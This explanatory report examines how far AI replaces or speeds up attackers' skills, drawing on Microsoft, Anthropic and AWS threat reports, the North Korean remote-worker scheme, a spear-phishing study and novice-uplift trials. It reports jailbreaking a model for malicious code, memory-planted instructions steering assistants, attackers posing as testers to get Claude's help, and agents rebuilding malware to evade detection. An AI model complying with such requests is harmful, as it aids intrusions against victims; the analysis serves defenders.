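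The choice of groups may partly reflect who did the research. Schlomer said on Microsoft's podcast that he and a fellow analyst on the report both specialise in North Korea. He also thought that these two groups had adopted AI the fastest because they have more freedom to experiment than North Korea's more bureaucratic hacking units. The absence of Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups from the 2026 report is not evidence that they had stopped using AI.

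The 2026 report also contains several sample prompts. Microsoft presented them as things attackers "could" or "might" ask, so they are better read as illustrations than as records of what attackers typed.

Microsoft also returned to prompt injection, for which it had given no case in 2024. It reported seeing attackers use the technique against companies' AI systems, but again named no one. In the example it described most fully, ordinary companies, not hackers, had planted instructions in AI assistants' memory so that the assistants would favour their products.

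### From "productivity tool" to "force multiplier"

Microsoft described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers in 2024 and as a "force multiplier" in 2026. The second phrase is a military term for anything that lets the same number of people achieve more. The two descriptions mean almost the same thing, though the second sounds more alarming.

Microsoft's other conclusions changed more. In 2024 the groups were still trying out the models, while in 2026 Microsoft described attackers who used AI routinely. It also said more about skill, writing that AI lets people with less expertise do some technical tasks.

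Microsoft barely changed its judgement of how novel hackers' use of AI was. In 2026 it wrote that AI speeds up existing post-compromise work "rather than introducing fundamentally new behaviors", and that people still chose the targets. Its follow-up post said that AI was "upgrading" attacks as well as accelerating them, but that the techniques had not fundamentally changed. By "upgrading", Microsoft seems to have meant making attacks more precise and more numerous.

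On Microsoft's podcast, DeGrippo asked Schlomer whether North Korean groups' activity over the previous two months was materially different from two years earlier. Schlomer thought it was "still pretty early" but expected to answer "absolutely" in another six months. Nearly seven months later, the opening statement of Microsoft's (2026) annual report described AI agents as "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". According to Coker's account of the report, attackers with AI had cut the time for finding credentials, moving through a network and copying data out from days to minutes. But Microsoft wrote that none of this amounted to new attack methods.

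A familiar kind of attack can become much more dangerous if it gets faster, because defenders rely on having some time between a break-in and the theft of data. If attackers need only minutes, an alert that someone reads the next morning comes too late to prevent the theft. It is harder to tell how much of the speed comes from AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by a security researcher, points out that very few people can see how attackers work internally, and that the rest speculate about what AI might automate without knowing what attackers had already automated. Microsoft can see more than most, but in its March 2026 report it did not say how long any post-compromise task had taken before attackers used AI.

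### "AI at every stage"

Several news sites summarised the 2026 report by saying that hackers use AI at every stage of an attack. Abrams (2026) used the headline *Microsoft: Hackers abusing AI at every stage of cyberattacks*. VPNCentral's headline was nearly identical, *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, but it added that people still control the targeting. SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon* (2026) went a little further.

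The headline is a fair summary of what Microsoft wrote, because Microsoft listed uses of AI from reconnaissance to ransom demands. But the headline can also be read to mean that a typical attack now involves AI from beginning to end, and the table doesn't support that. The table combines what different attackers do, and Microsoft never followed a single attack through all the stages in the report.

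Microsoft came closest to describing such an attack when it discussed the report's two main North Korean groups. It wrote that Jasper Sleet uses AI across the attack lifecycle to get hired, stay hired and misuse its access, but it gave examples of only the first two. On the podcast, the analyst who tracks Coral Sleet, introduced only as Vlad, said the group had AI "as a core in every step of the workflow". This claim is stronger than the headline's because it is about one group, but the report's examples for Coral Sleet cover only creating, testing and deploying malware.

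Some coverage overstated the evidence. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* attributed the post-compromise uses, including privilege escalation and the theft of sensitive records, to North Korean groups. Microsoft had attributed them only to "threat actors", without naming a group. The mistake is easy to make because all the groups Microsoft did name were North Korean.

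SecureWorld described a case missing from Microsoft's report. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported LameHug, malware that contacts a language model called Qwen for instructions during an attack. SecureWorld linked it to APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and had described two years earlier as asking for help with basic scripts. LameHug is stronger evidence of AI use after a break-in than anything Microsoft gave for the seven stages.

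Microsoft published a case of its own on 1 December 2026, almost nine months after the report. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes attackers who used AI to speed up break-ins on Linux servers. Microsoft listed lateral movement among the post's topics.

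## How far does AI replace language skill and a believable identity?

AI can now replace most of the skill needed to write convincingly in a foreign language, but it is less able to replace a person in a live conversation. A false identity also requires things a model can't supply, such as a real person's identity number or an address where an employer can send a laptop.

Three of the five groups in Microsoft's 2024 report had used language models for messages that were probably meant for their targets. At least one of them, Emerald Sleet, did not need AI to run its operation. Greg Schlomer said on Microsoft's podcast that the group had used nearly the same method for almost a decade, writing to officials and policy experts, and for most of that time it had no chatbot. In his view, the emails had changed because they no longer contained the usual signs of phishing, such as misspellings and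 a non-native speaker's odd phrasing, which companies have long taught their staff to look for. Schlomer did not say whether more people were falling for the emails.

### The remote-worker scheme before AI

Keeping up a false identity for months takes much more than writing one good email. Jasper Sleet has thousands of North Korean IT workers doing this in remote jobs abroad. Their wages go to the North Korean government. Some also steal source code or trade secrets, and some have threatened to publish company data unless their employers pay.

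The scheme was already large before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Microsoft cites a US government finding that more than 300 American companies unknowingly employed such workers between 2020 and 2022. In January 2025, US prosecutors charged two North Koreans and three accomplices over work done between 2018 and 2024. The group had got work from at least 64 companies, ten of which paid a total of at least $866,255.

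In June 2025, Microsoft described the workers as highly skilled, and some employers had told it these workers were among their most talented staff. They could do the job but had to get it while pretending to be someone else. On the podcast, Microsoft's team said one limit on the scheme had been how quickly workers could build believable personas, with the profiles and emails these require. With AI, the team said, the limit was the number of hours in a day to apply for jobs. That is probably too simple, because every new job also creates work for accomplices.

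### One fake applicant, step by step

Suppose a North Korean programmer living in China wants a job at a software company in Chicago. This example is invented, but Microsoft or Anthropic has reported each method he uses.

He first needs an American identity, either stolen or rented from someone who knows what it will be used for. Both kinds come with a real name, date of birth and identity number. AI can suggest names that suit a nationality and email addresses to match, but an invented name is not much use in a background check.

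He then gives a chatbot the company's job advert and asks which skills it requires. The chatbot writes a matching résumé and cover letter, and helps him fill an online portfolio with work he supposedly did. Microsoft noticed that the workers' documents were becoming more polished, with fewer grammatical errors. The chatbot replaces a skill he lacks if he doesn't already write decent English. If he does, it mostly speeds up his writing, so he can apply for many more jobs.

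A worker uses Faceswap to put his own face into stolen identity documents, and an AI tool to turn a snapshot into a professional portrait. Someone good at photo editing could have done both without AI. Workers have used versions of one portrait for several supposed applicants, which a careful recruiter might spot.

The interview is harder because voice-changing software can hide the workers' accents but can't help them understand a question. They therefore rehearse with scripts, which include a reason they have to work from home. They also use AI for mock interviews and for help during coding tests. When an employer wants to see them, they may claim the camera is broken or pay an accomplice to stand in. In June 2025 Microsoft had not itself seen the workers combine AI-generated voice and video, but it warned that doing so could let them attend interviews without a stand-in.

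If he gets the job, the company sends a laptop to the address of an accomplice in the United States, whom Microsoft calls a facilitator. The facilitator keeps it switched on in a "laptop farm", a room of such machines, so that the programmer can control it from China while appearing to work in America. Facilitators also help workers pass background checks, open bank accounts and buy phone numbers. Jasper Sleet has advertised for facilitators, presenting the role as a partnership with a remote job candidate.

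From then on he uses AI to translate documents, answer colleagues, write code and keep his tone consistent across messages.

| Step | Skill that AI supplies or speeds up | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Knowing which names sound plausible | A stolen or rented identity |
| Application | Writing English and matching the advert | Accounts on job and networking sites |
| Photographs | Photo editing | The worker's face and the stolen documents |
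| Interview | Hiding an accent, preparing answers | Live conversation, often a stand-in |
| Equipment and pay | None reported | An address, an internet connection, a bank account |
| Daily work | Writing English and, for some workers, programming | Meetings and appearances in person |

None of the writing requires a jailbreak, because genuine applicants ask chatbots for the same things. Microsoft's team pointed out on the podcast that this makes the scheme harder for AI companies to stop than malware development.

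### People still hired for their English

At least one North Korean cell was still recruiting people for their spoken English in 2026. In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) describes getting invited into the cell's online workspaces and following a new recruit, Jasmine, through her first three weeks. Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview. The cell recruited her as a "caller", someone chosen for her spoken English who attends interviews and client meetings while others do the technical work. Within days she had an interview with a client's chief executive.

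This is only one cell, and Schlomer said on Microsoft's podcast that cells use different tools and tactics. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a cell that the security company Nisos had infiltrated. That cell used AI in interviews but still needed a laptop farm in the United States.

TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found the fake applicants had also moved beyond IT and were seeking work in healthcare, sales and marketing. Sales and marketing jobs depend heavily on fluent English, so AI may have made them easier to get. But technology companies may also have become better at spotting fake programmers, which would push the workers towards other industries. According to Huntress, the applicants still used stolen identities and forged documents alongside AI.

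Good English doesn't hide some of the clues that give these workers away. *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet's Insider Access Campaign* (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025) describes an investigation that Microsoft says protected more than 40 organisations. Its analysts noticed that a single device was confirming the sign-ins of several supposed employees at the same company. Some accounts also signed in from a Western address and then from Russia or China.

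### Could the workers do the job without AI?

Anthropic's view of the workers' abilities was very different from Microsoft's. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes many accounts that the company linked to the scheme and banned. Anthropic judged that their users did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. Yet they were passing technical interviews and, according to public reporting, holding jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

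Anthropic found that 61% of the workers' Claude use was for building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% for other programming and scripting, 10% for interview preparation, and 3% for work on servers and databases. About 80% of the use was consistent with someone who already had a job. Anthropic's categories don't include messages to colleagues, so they don't show how much of the help was with language.

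The sample requests reveal more about language skill, although Anthropic published simulated versions, not the originals. In one, a worker asks what a smiley made of punctuation marks means. In another, the worker doesn't understand a remark about the first picnic of the season. A colleague might have found either question very strange from someone who claimed to have grown up in Ohio.

If Anthropic is right, this is a clear case of skill replacement and heavy reliance. A worker who can't program would probably lose the job without a model, whereas a skilled one would only get slower. The scheme could also grow. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at places such as Kim Chaek University of Technology, which probably limited how many it could send out, and Anthropic argued that AI had removed that limit.

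But Anthropic could see only what the workers asked Claude to do, not what they could do without it. An experienced programmer who hands every task to a model can look much like a beginner. The basic questions are better evidence that the workers lacked skill, since an expert would hardly need to ask how to check whether a programming language is installed. Even so, an account's questions may not reflect one worker's abilities. Someone hired as a caller, like Jasmine, might ask simple technical questions to prepare for a meeting while a colleague writes the code.

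Workers who need little help are also less likely to appear in Anthropic's data. Anthropic described an "apparent dependency" in its summary and a "complete dependency" in its findings, but the first phrase fits the evidence better. There are thousands of workers in loosely organised cells, so some may be talented, as Microsoft reported, while others struggle, as Anthropic reported. Neither company published figures showing which kind is more common.

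### Can AI write phishing emails as well as an expert?

Researchers can test phishing more directly by sending people emails and counting how many click. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did this with 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

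| Type of email | How closely it was tailored | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, adapted from real spam | Hardly at all | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group, suited to students and researchers | 54% |
| Written by AI | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person checking | A separate email for each person | 56% |

For the AI emails, a tool built on language models searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and used it to write a message. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. A participant might get an invitation to collaborate that mentioned their recent paper, while everyone sent the experts' email got the same offer of research work.

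The equal scores don't prove that the AI was exactly as good as the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 28 percentage points in either direction. The experts also had a harder task because they had to write one email to suit everyone, and they might have done better with a separate email for each person. The gap between the AI emails and the generic one is much too large to be due to chance.

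The AI also had expert help from the researchers, who spent considerable effort on a long set of instructions for it, drawing on established research into persuasion. The experiment therefore shows that experts can build a tool that writes like an expert, and a beginner can then use that tool. It doesn't show that a beginner would get the same results with an ordinary chatbot.

The clearest benefit was speed. Researching and writing to one person by hand took about 34 minutes, based on four attempts. When AI did the work and a person checked it, the time fell to less than three minutes. The fully automatic version took no human time and cost about four cents per email. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may well get more people to click. In studies from the year before, AI still needed a person's help to match the experts.

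### Where Microsoft's click rates came from

Microsoft's figures of 54% for AI phishing and 12% for ordinary phishing almost certainly come from this experiment. Microsoft published both in 2025, before repeating them in its RSAC conference post, and used the term "AI-automated", as Heiding and colleagues do. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, an article on Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, gives the same two rates and adds that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The experiment's paper also includes that number, which comes from an economic model.

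The two rates come from emails that researchers sent to about fifty people in two of the four groups, so they don't describe real attackers. A click meant only that someone had followed a link, not that they had entered a password.

The comparison also leaves out the experts' result, which is the most useful for judging state-backed groups. Unlike the generic emails, the AI emails were both written by a model and tailored to the reader. Without AI, the experts also reached 54% with an email they tailored only loosely. Most of the gap between 12% and 54% may therefore come from tailoring.

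AI could make a big difference to a criminal who sends the same fake parcel notice to a million people, because tailoring each message by hand would take far too long. Emerald Sleet was already writing to chosen experts about their own subject. For a group like that, it is fairer to compare AI with the human experts in the experiment, which found that AI saved a lot of time but did not clearly increase clicks.

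### A hundred lures from Onyx Sleet

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft*, published on 29 October 2026, provides evidence of a state-backed group producing tailored lures in bulk. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft found more than 100 PDF files that Onyx Sleet, another North Korean group, had created in August and September to phish South Korean users. The files contained details specific to their targets. Their metadata showed that the group had made dozens at a time within minutes, and Microsoft thought it highly likely that they came from an AI platform.

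Microsoft's explanation is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. No one could research and write dozens of tailored documents by hand in a few minutes, but the metadata records only when someone created the files, not how long the preparation took. Attackers could have collected the details beforehand and used an ordinary script to insert them into a template.

If Onyx Sleet did use AI, it seems mostly to have sped up work the group could already do. North and South Koreans share a language, so the group did not need a model to translate, although one might have helped with South Korean vocabulary and style. The main advantage would have been producing more lures and, as with look-alike domains, replacing them once defenders blocked them.

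Microsoft drew a similar conclusion about Jade Sleet, a North Korean group that posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week in June 2026. Each company had its own web domains, social media profiles and apparent knowledge of its industry. Microsoft took the speed and breadth of the work as signs that the group used AI, but a large enough team could have prepared the companies in advance.

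The same research found what may be AI-generated voice and video in Emerald Sleet's operations. If analysts confirm this, the group will have moved from drafting emails with AI to imitating how people look and sound.

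## How far does AI replace programming and hacking skill?

AI can now write working attack tools for people who could not write them alone, and it can take a low-skilled attacker far into a badly protected network. Most published evidence on trained state-backed teams shows AI speeding up work they could already do. Evidence on this question dates quickly. In late 2025 chatbots gave beginners little measurable help with a set of hacking exercises, but by April 2026 AI agents could complete the same exercises almost unaided.

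### From short scripts to malware

Coral Sleet used AI coding tools to write and rebuild malware, going well beyond the short scripts of 2024. Microsoft wrote that the group's capabilities had grown rapidly as a result. AI agents also set up the group's fake company websites and servers and helped it test and deploy payloads quickly.

Rebuilding malware helps attackers because security software recognises much of it by features of its code. A group that has a program rewritten in another programming language can keep using the same idea after defenders have learned to spot the old version.

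AI replaced skill here only if Coral Sleet's programmers did not already know the second language. Otherwise, it sped up work they could already do. Microsoft wrote that AI lets attackers renew their malware "without requiring deep expertise across every stage" of development, which suggests some replacement, but it was writing about attackers in general. It did not say how long Coral Sleet took to build its malware before using AI, or how many people worked on it.

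The group's malware includes OtterCookie. Anthropic linked it to Contagious Interview, a North Korean campaign that sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests with malware hidden in them. On 22 October 2024 the attackers behind the campaign opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic banned two of them before anyone had typed a request, and the attackers abandoned the others. They already had working malware by then, and losing access to Claude did not stop them from developing OtterCookie, although they may have used another company's model.

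In 2024 a model refused to help Salmon Typhoon develop code that looked malicious. In 2026 Microsoft reported that Coral Sleet had obtained malicious code by jailbreaking a model. This doesn't prove that safeguards weakened, because Microsoft did not name the model in the 2026 case or say how often it had refused. Refusals can also slow people down without stopping them. In the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

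### Signs of AI-written code

Microsoft found emoji and chatty comments typical of AI-written code in Coral Sleet's malware, including a sample of OtterCookie. Green check marks stood for successful requests and red crosses for errors. One comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, reads, "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed".

The comment is probably better evidence than the emoji, because it sounds like a coding assistant telling its user that it has left something unfinished. But programmers also leave such notes for themselves and their colleagues. Coral Sleet could have copied the passage from a public project, or written the program and asked AI only to add the status messages. Someone could even have planted the signs to mislead analysts, although that seems like a lot of trouble for little benefit.

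Such a sign is weaker evidence of AI help the more often it also appears in code written without AI. Suppose half of all AI-assisted programs contain these emoji, and an analyst initially thinks a program is equally likely to be AI-assisted or not. If only 5% of other programs contain them, finding some raises the probability of AI help to 91%. If 25% do, the probability rises only to 67%. Microsoft did not publish any such rates.

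Microsoft also advised defenders to look for general signs of AI-written code: long names that restate the obvious, needlessly complicated structure, and inconsistent names for related things. It did not say that it had found these in OtterCookie. Even proof that a model wrote the sample would not show whether Coral Sleet's programmers could have written it themselves.

Six months earlier, Microsoft had made a similar judgement about a phishing campaign. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes emails, detected on 18 August 2025, with an attachment that looked like a PDF but was an image file of a type that can contain code. The attackers had disguised the harmful instructions as business vocabulary. This disguise was unusual enough that Microsoft's analysts suspected AI, so they asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI product for security staff, whether a model had written the code.

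Copilot judged this highly likely and gave five reasons:

- Names combined descriptive English words with random characters.
- The structure was over-built.
- Comments were wordy and generic.
- The method of disguise was thorough but formulaic.
- The file included formal elements that the attack did not need.

These observations are reasonable, but ordinary software for disguising code also produces random names and repetitive steps. Microsoft did not say how often Copilot is right about such questions, and its analysts had asked about a file they already suspected. Microsoft called AI authorship only "likely".

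The two lists of signs also conflict on naming. In 2025 Copilot listed consistent naming as evidence of AI, while in 2026 Microsoft told defenders to look for inconsistent naming. A model might well produce either, depending on the request, but if both count as evidence, an analyst can't learn very much from naming style.

Microsoft's filters blocked the campaign using clues that didn't depend on who had written the code, such as emails addressed to their own sender, the misleading file name and a web domain already linked to phishing.

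### Six hundred firewalls

A campaign in early 2026 gives much better evidence of skill replacement, because the attacker left plans, notes and tools on a server that anyone could open. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post from Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who was probably after money. AWS thought the attacker was one person or a small group, with no known link to a government. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. These are firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

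Getting in did not take much skill. The attacker looked for devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts without multi-factor authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices.

AI did more of the work around and after the break-ins. It wrote scripts to sort the stolen settings, a tool to map victims' internal networks, and step-by-step attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, the second for help moving further into a network. In one case, the attacker gave a model a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more systems.

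This was enough for the attacker to steal complete password databases from several organisations. The attacker also tried to get into backup servers, which is often preparation for ransomware that locks a victim's files until they pay. Victims with intact backups have less reason to pay.

But the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. The attacker recorded in notes that victims had already fixed the flaw, had closed the connection the attack needed, or were running a version of the software that the attack didn't work on. According to AWS, the attacker could not work out why an attempt had failed, prepare custom attack code or improvise when a standard method didn't work. In the notes on one victim, the attacker concluded that its most important systems were well protected. When defences held, the attacker looked for easier targets.

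AI had therefore replaced the skill of writing tools and knowing the usual next step, but the attacker still lacked the skill to deal with surprises. Some of these failures are weak evidence of a lack of skill, because an expert can't exploit a flaw that the victim has fixed either, although an expert would have been more likely to find another way in.

The count of 600 devices is also a poor measure of what AI contributed. Attackers have long used ordinary software to scan the internet and try passwords, and this attacker relied heavily on free hacking tools. AWS judged that the operation would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That judgment is most convincing for the custom tools, because AWS would normally have expected so many varied tools to come from a well-resourced group of developers.

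AWS also recognised AI in the style of the code, citing comments that merely repeated a function's name, a simplistic design, and more effort spent on formatting than on making the tool work well. Microsoft had treated the opposite, over-built design, as a sign of AI, so design seems no more reliable a clue than naming. AWS did not have to depend on style here, because it also had the AI-generated plans.

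### The ransomware seller

Anthropic's August 2025 report described an attacker who depended even more on AI. This person, based in Britain, had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for making other programs harder to detect cost $1,200.

According to Anthropic, the seller did not appear able to program the encryption, hide the malware from security software or solve complex technical problems without Claude. The product still became more sophisticated. It began with basic encryption and evasion, and later versions had more advanced ways of reaching and controlling victims' computers.

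If Anthropic was right about the seller's abilities, AI had replaced almost all the programming skill the business needed, and the seller relied on it completely. Anthropic did not report how many copies the seller had sold or whether anyone had used them in an attack. The customers may have gained little from AI beyond another supplier, since criminals could already buy ransomware written by skilled programmers.

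As with the North Korean IT workers, Anthropic had to infer what someone couldn't do from what they asked a model to do. This is difficult because skilled programmers can also rely heavily on AI. In another case in the same report, a Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write much of their malware, but had strong knowledge of the inner workings of Windows and understood what the code needed to do. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

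### Testing beginners

Another weakness of case studies is that companies tend to write about attackers who achieved something. They rarely hear about beginners who asked a chatbot for help, made no progress and gave up. Controlled trials can include those beginners.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the RAND trial to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants worked on three series of linked challenges, with each series representing a complete attack. Those with AI could use several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody finished the harder series, with or without AI.

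AI helped novices most on the opening questions and less on the later tasks. Aguirre and colleagues call the early gain "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. AWS found something similar in the FortiGate campaign, where AI helped the attacker get started but didn't make up for inexperience once the work became difficult.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then repeated the challenges with AI agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The human participants had had eight hours. The instructions to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

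The difference probably comes partly from better models and partly from how people use them. A novice has to understand, try out and correct a chatbot's advice, whereas an agent runs the commands, reads the errors and tries again, so the user's skill matters much less. The FortiGate attacker was bad at exactly these tasks.

The second study, though, tested agents without giving them to a new group of novices. In at least one run, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target. No one was defending the target systems. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that unskilled novices could probably exploit many systems with unfixed flaws "very soon, if not now". They called for future tests to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

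Other measurements suggest that results from 2025 models were soon out of date. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon" in hacking, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, the horizon would more than triple between August 2025, the date of the newest chatbots in the RAND trial, and April 2026, when the agents completed the same challenges.

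The research firm Lyptus found a similar pace in tests with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex solved half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. Both sets of figures measure what models can do by themselves. A novice who doesn't know what to ask for, or when to distrust the answer, may get less out of the models.

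### What a hacking contest adds

Neither RAND study included many top experts, but a contest in November 2025 allows a rough comparison. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI. Every team attempted at least one of 36 hacking challenges over 72 hours. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the teams without AI.

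| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Among stronger teams, AI made less difference to how many challenges they solved and more to how fast they solved them. This is consistent with AI mostly replacing skill for weaker teams and mostly speeding up stronger ones. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

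The contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box also ranked teams by their results, not their prior skill, so a mediocre team with an excellent agent could appear among the elite. The top 5% of AI teams was also a small group, with fewer than ten teams.

Published accounts of the contest also differ on speed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average, while Hack The Box found them 43% faster. Both figures could be correct, because Hack The Box used the median, which a few extremely slow teams would hardly affect. Mitchell (2026) reports such teams in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*. The weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they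 got stuck in unproductive loops. AI may therefore help beginners solve more problems, but not solve them faster.

Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and it mainly recommended that companies train their staff to work with AI. The pattern in the table does not depend on that advice, but it would be more convincing if someone without a product to sell had repeated the comparison.

### Trained teams

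The evidence about state-backed teams comes from case studies, because researchers can't run randomised trials on Russian or Chinese intelligence officers. Most of these studies show skilled people working faster with AI.

Hackers who use AI at many stages of an attack may still be skilled. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese attacker who had spent nine months targeting Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and other important systems. The attacker was an expert in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, but still used Claude in 12 of the 14 attack stages then in MITRE's catalogue.

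A Russian espionage operation provides a clearer example of acceleration. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) links it to a group called Midnight Blizzard. AI agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if one could, changed and rebuilt the malware until it went unnoticed. Espionage groups have always replaced tools that defenders learned to recognise, but this took time and money. Anthropic argued that a group with such automation could, at least in theory, replace its tools faster than defenders can update theirs. Acceleration alone may therefore weaken an important defence, the detection of known tools.

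Anthropic also made the best case against distinguishing between novices, who gain skills from AI, and state-backed teams, who gain speed. It wrote, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In its view, states used to stand out because they could afford the specialists and custom tools that a large operation needs. AI now supplies much of this to anyone, so a state-backed team differs from a lone attacker more in intent than in sophistication.

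Its most striking example is a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, who used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software many websites run on, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The hacktivist also built a search engine for looking up individuals in tens of millions of stolen records. This work goes well beyond running the standard tools that the FortiGate attacker relied on.

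AI could also be replacing skills in state-backed teams, even where it seems from outside only to speed up their work. These teams consist of specialists, and a specialist in Windows malware may be close to a beginner with phones. The Russian group had malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and analysed the vision system of a military drone. Its members may have had all these skills already, but Anthropic did not establish that they did.

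Anthropic's cases are better evidence that one person can do the work of many than that the person needs no skill. Anthropic did not say how capable the hacktivist was before using AI. In another case, it found that two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. They were inexperienced compared with a veteran intelligence officer, but they were not novices in the RAND trial's sense. Anthropic also selected these cases because they were notable, and said they were not typical of the misuse it sees.

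Anthropic's evidence about suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, came closer to showing that AI can replace skill. They often gave AI a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and left the details to it. Anthropic thought many of them might not understand the systems they were stealing from. But they did know how to find stolen credentials, choose targets and sell or ransom the data, which are different skills.

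It therefore makes more sense to ask whether AI replaced skill or sped up work for individual tasks than for whole groups. Coral Sleet's campaign had working malware before its operators tried to open Claude accounts, so AI probably sped up much of its programming. Microsoft did not say whether the group could have built convincing company websites without AI, or who had made them before.

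## How much of an attack does AI carry out without a human?

AI agents can now do most of the technical work in some attacks, from breaking in to copying out data, while people choose the targets and occasionally step in. In March 2026, Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale. By late October, it was describing a large-scale campaign in which a state-backed group used them. In every case where researchers could see what the operator did, a person still decided the attack's goal.

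### From advice to action

Once the attackers in the Norwegian example are inside the analyst's mailbox, they want to reach the director's laptop. One of them could describe what she sees to a model, type the command it suggests, and return with the error message. She would still carry out every action on the institute's systems herself, as hackers did in all the uses of AI in Microsoft's 2024 report.

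With an agent, she would state the goal and provide access to hacking tools. The agent would plan a first step, run a tool, read the result and decide what to try next. If a step failed, it would look for the reason, adjust and try again, perhaps hundreds of times before she looked at the screen. Because the agent wouldn't wait for her between steps, it could set off an alarm and she might not notice until the institute had locked her out.

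Companies often describe automation as a share of the work, which can be misleading. If an agent runs 1,500 commands and a person makes five decisions, AI has taken 99.7% of the actions, but the five decisions may include whom to attack and what to steal. Ordinary scanning software, which hackers have used for decades, would score just as high. How a tool responds when a step fails is more informative, because a fixed script stops or repeats the step, while an agent can look for another way.

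### Microsoft's judgement in March

In its March report, Microsoft wrote that attackers mostly used AI to produce text, code or media. It had seen early experiments with agents but had "not yet observed large-scale use", which it attributed largely to problems with reliability and operations.

Microsoft did not define "large-scale" or describe the problems, but an agent could waste time by inventing a password or alert the victim by deleting the wrong file. If the agent runs on a company's model, that company can also see the requests and close the account.

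Coral Sleet was the only group Microsoft named as using AI agents, which it used to create fake websites, set up servers and test malware. Most of this was preparation, where a mistake does the attackers little harm.

### Two cases from 2025

Anthropic had already published two cases in which agents worked inside victims' networks. Its August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose which data to take, studied victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Seven months later, Microsoft listed some of these uses under "impact" but described no cases.

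*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the other case, which Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

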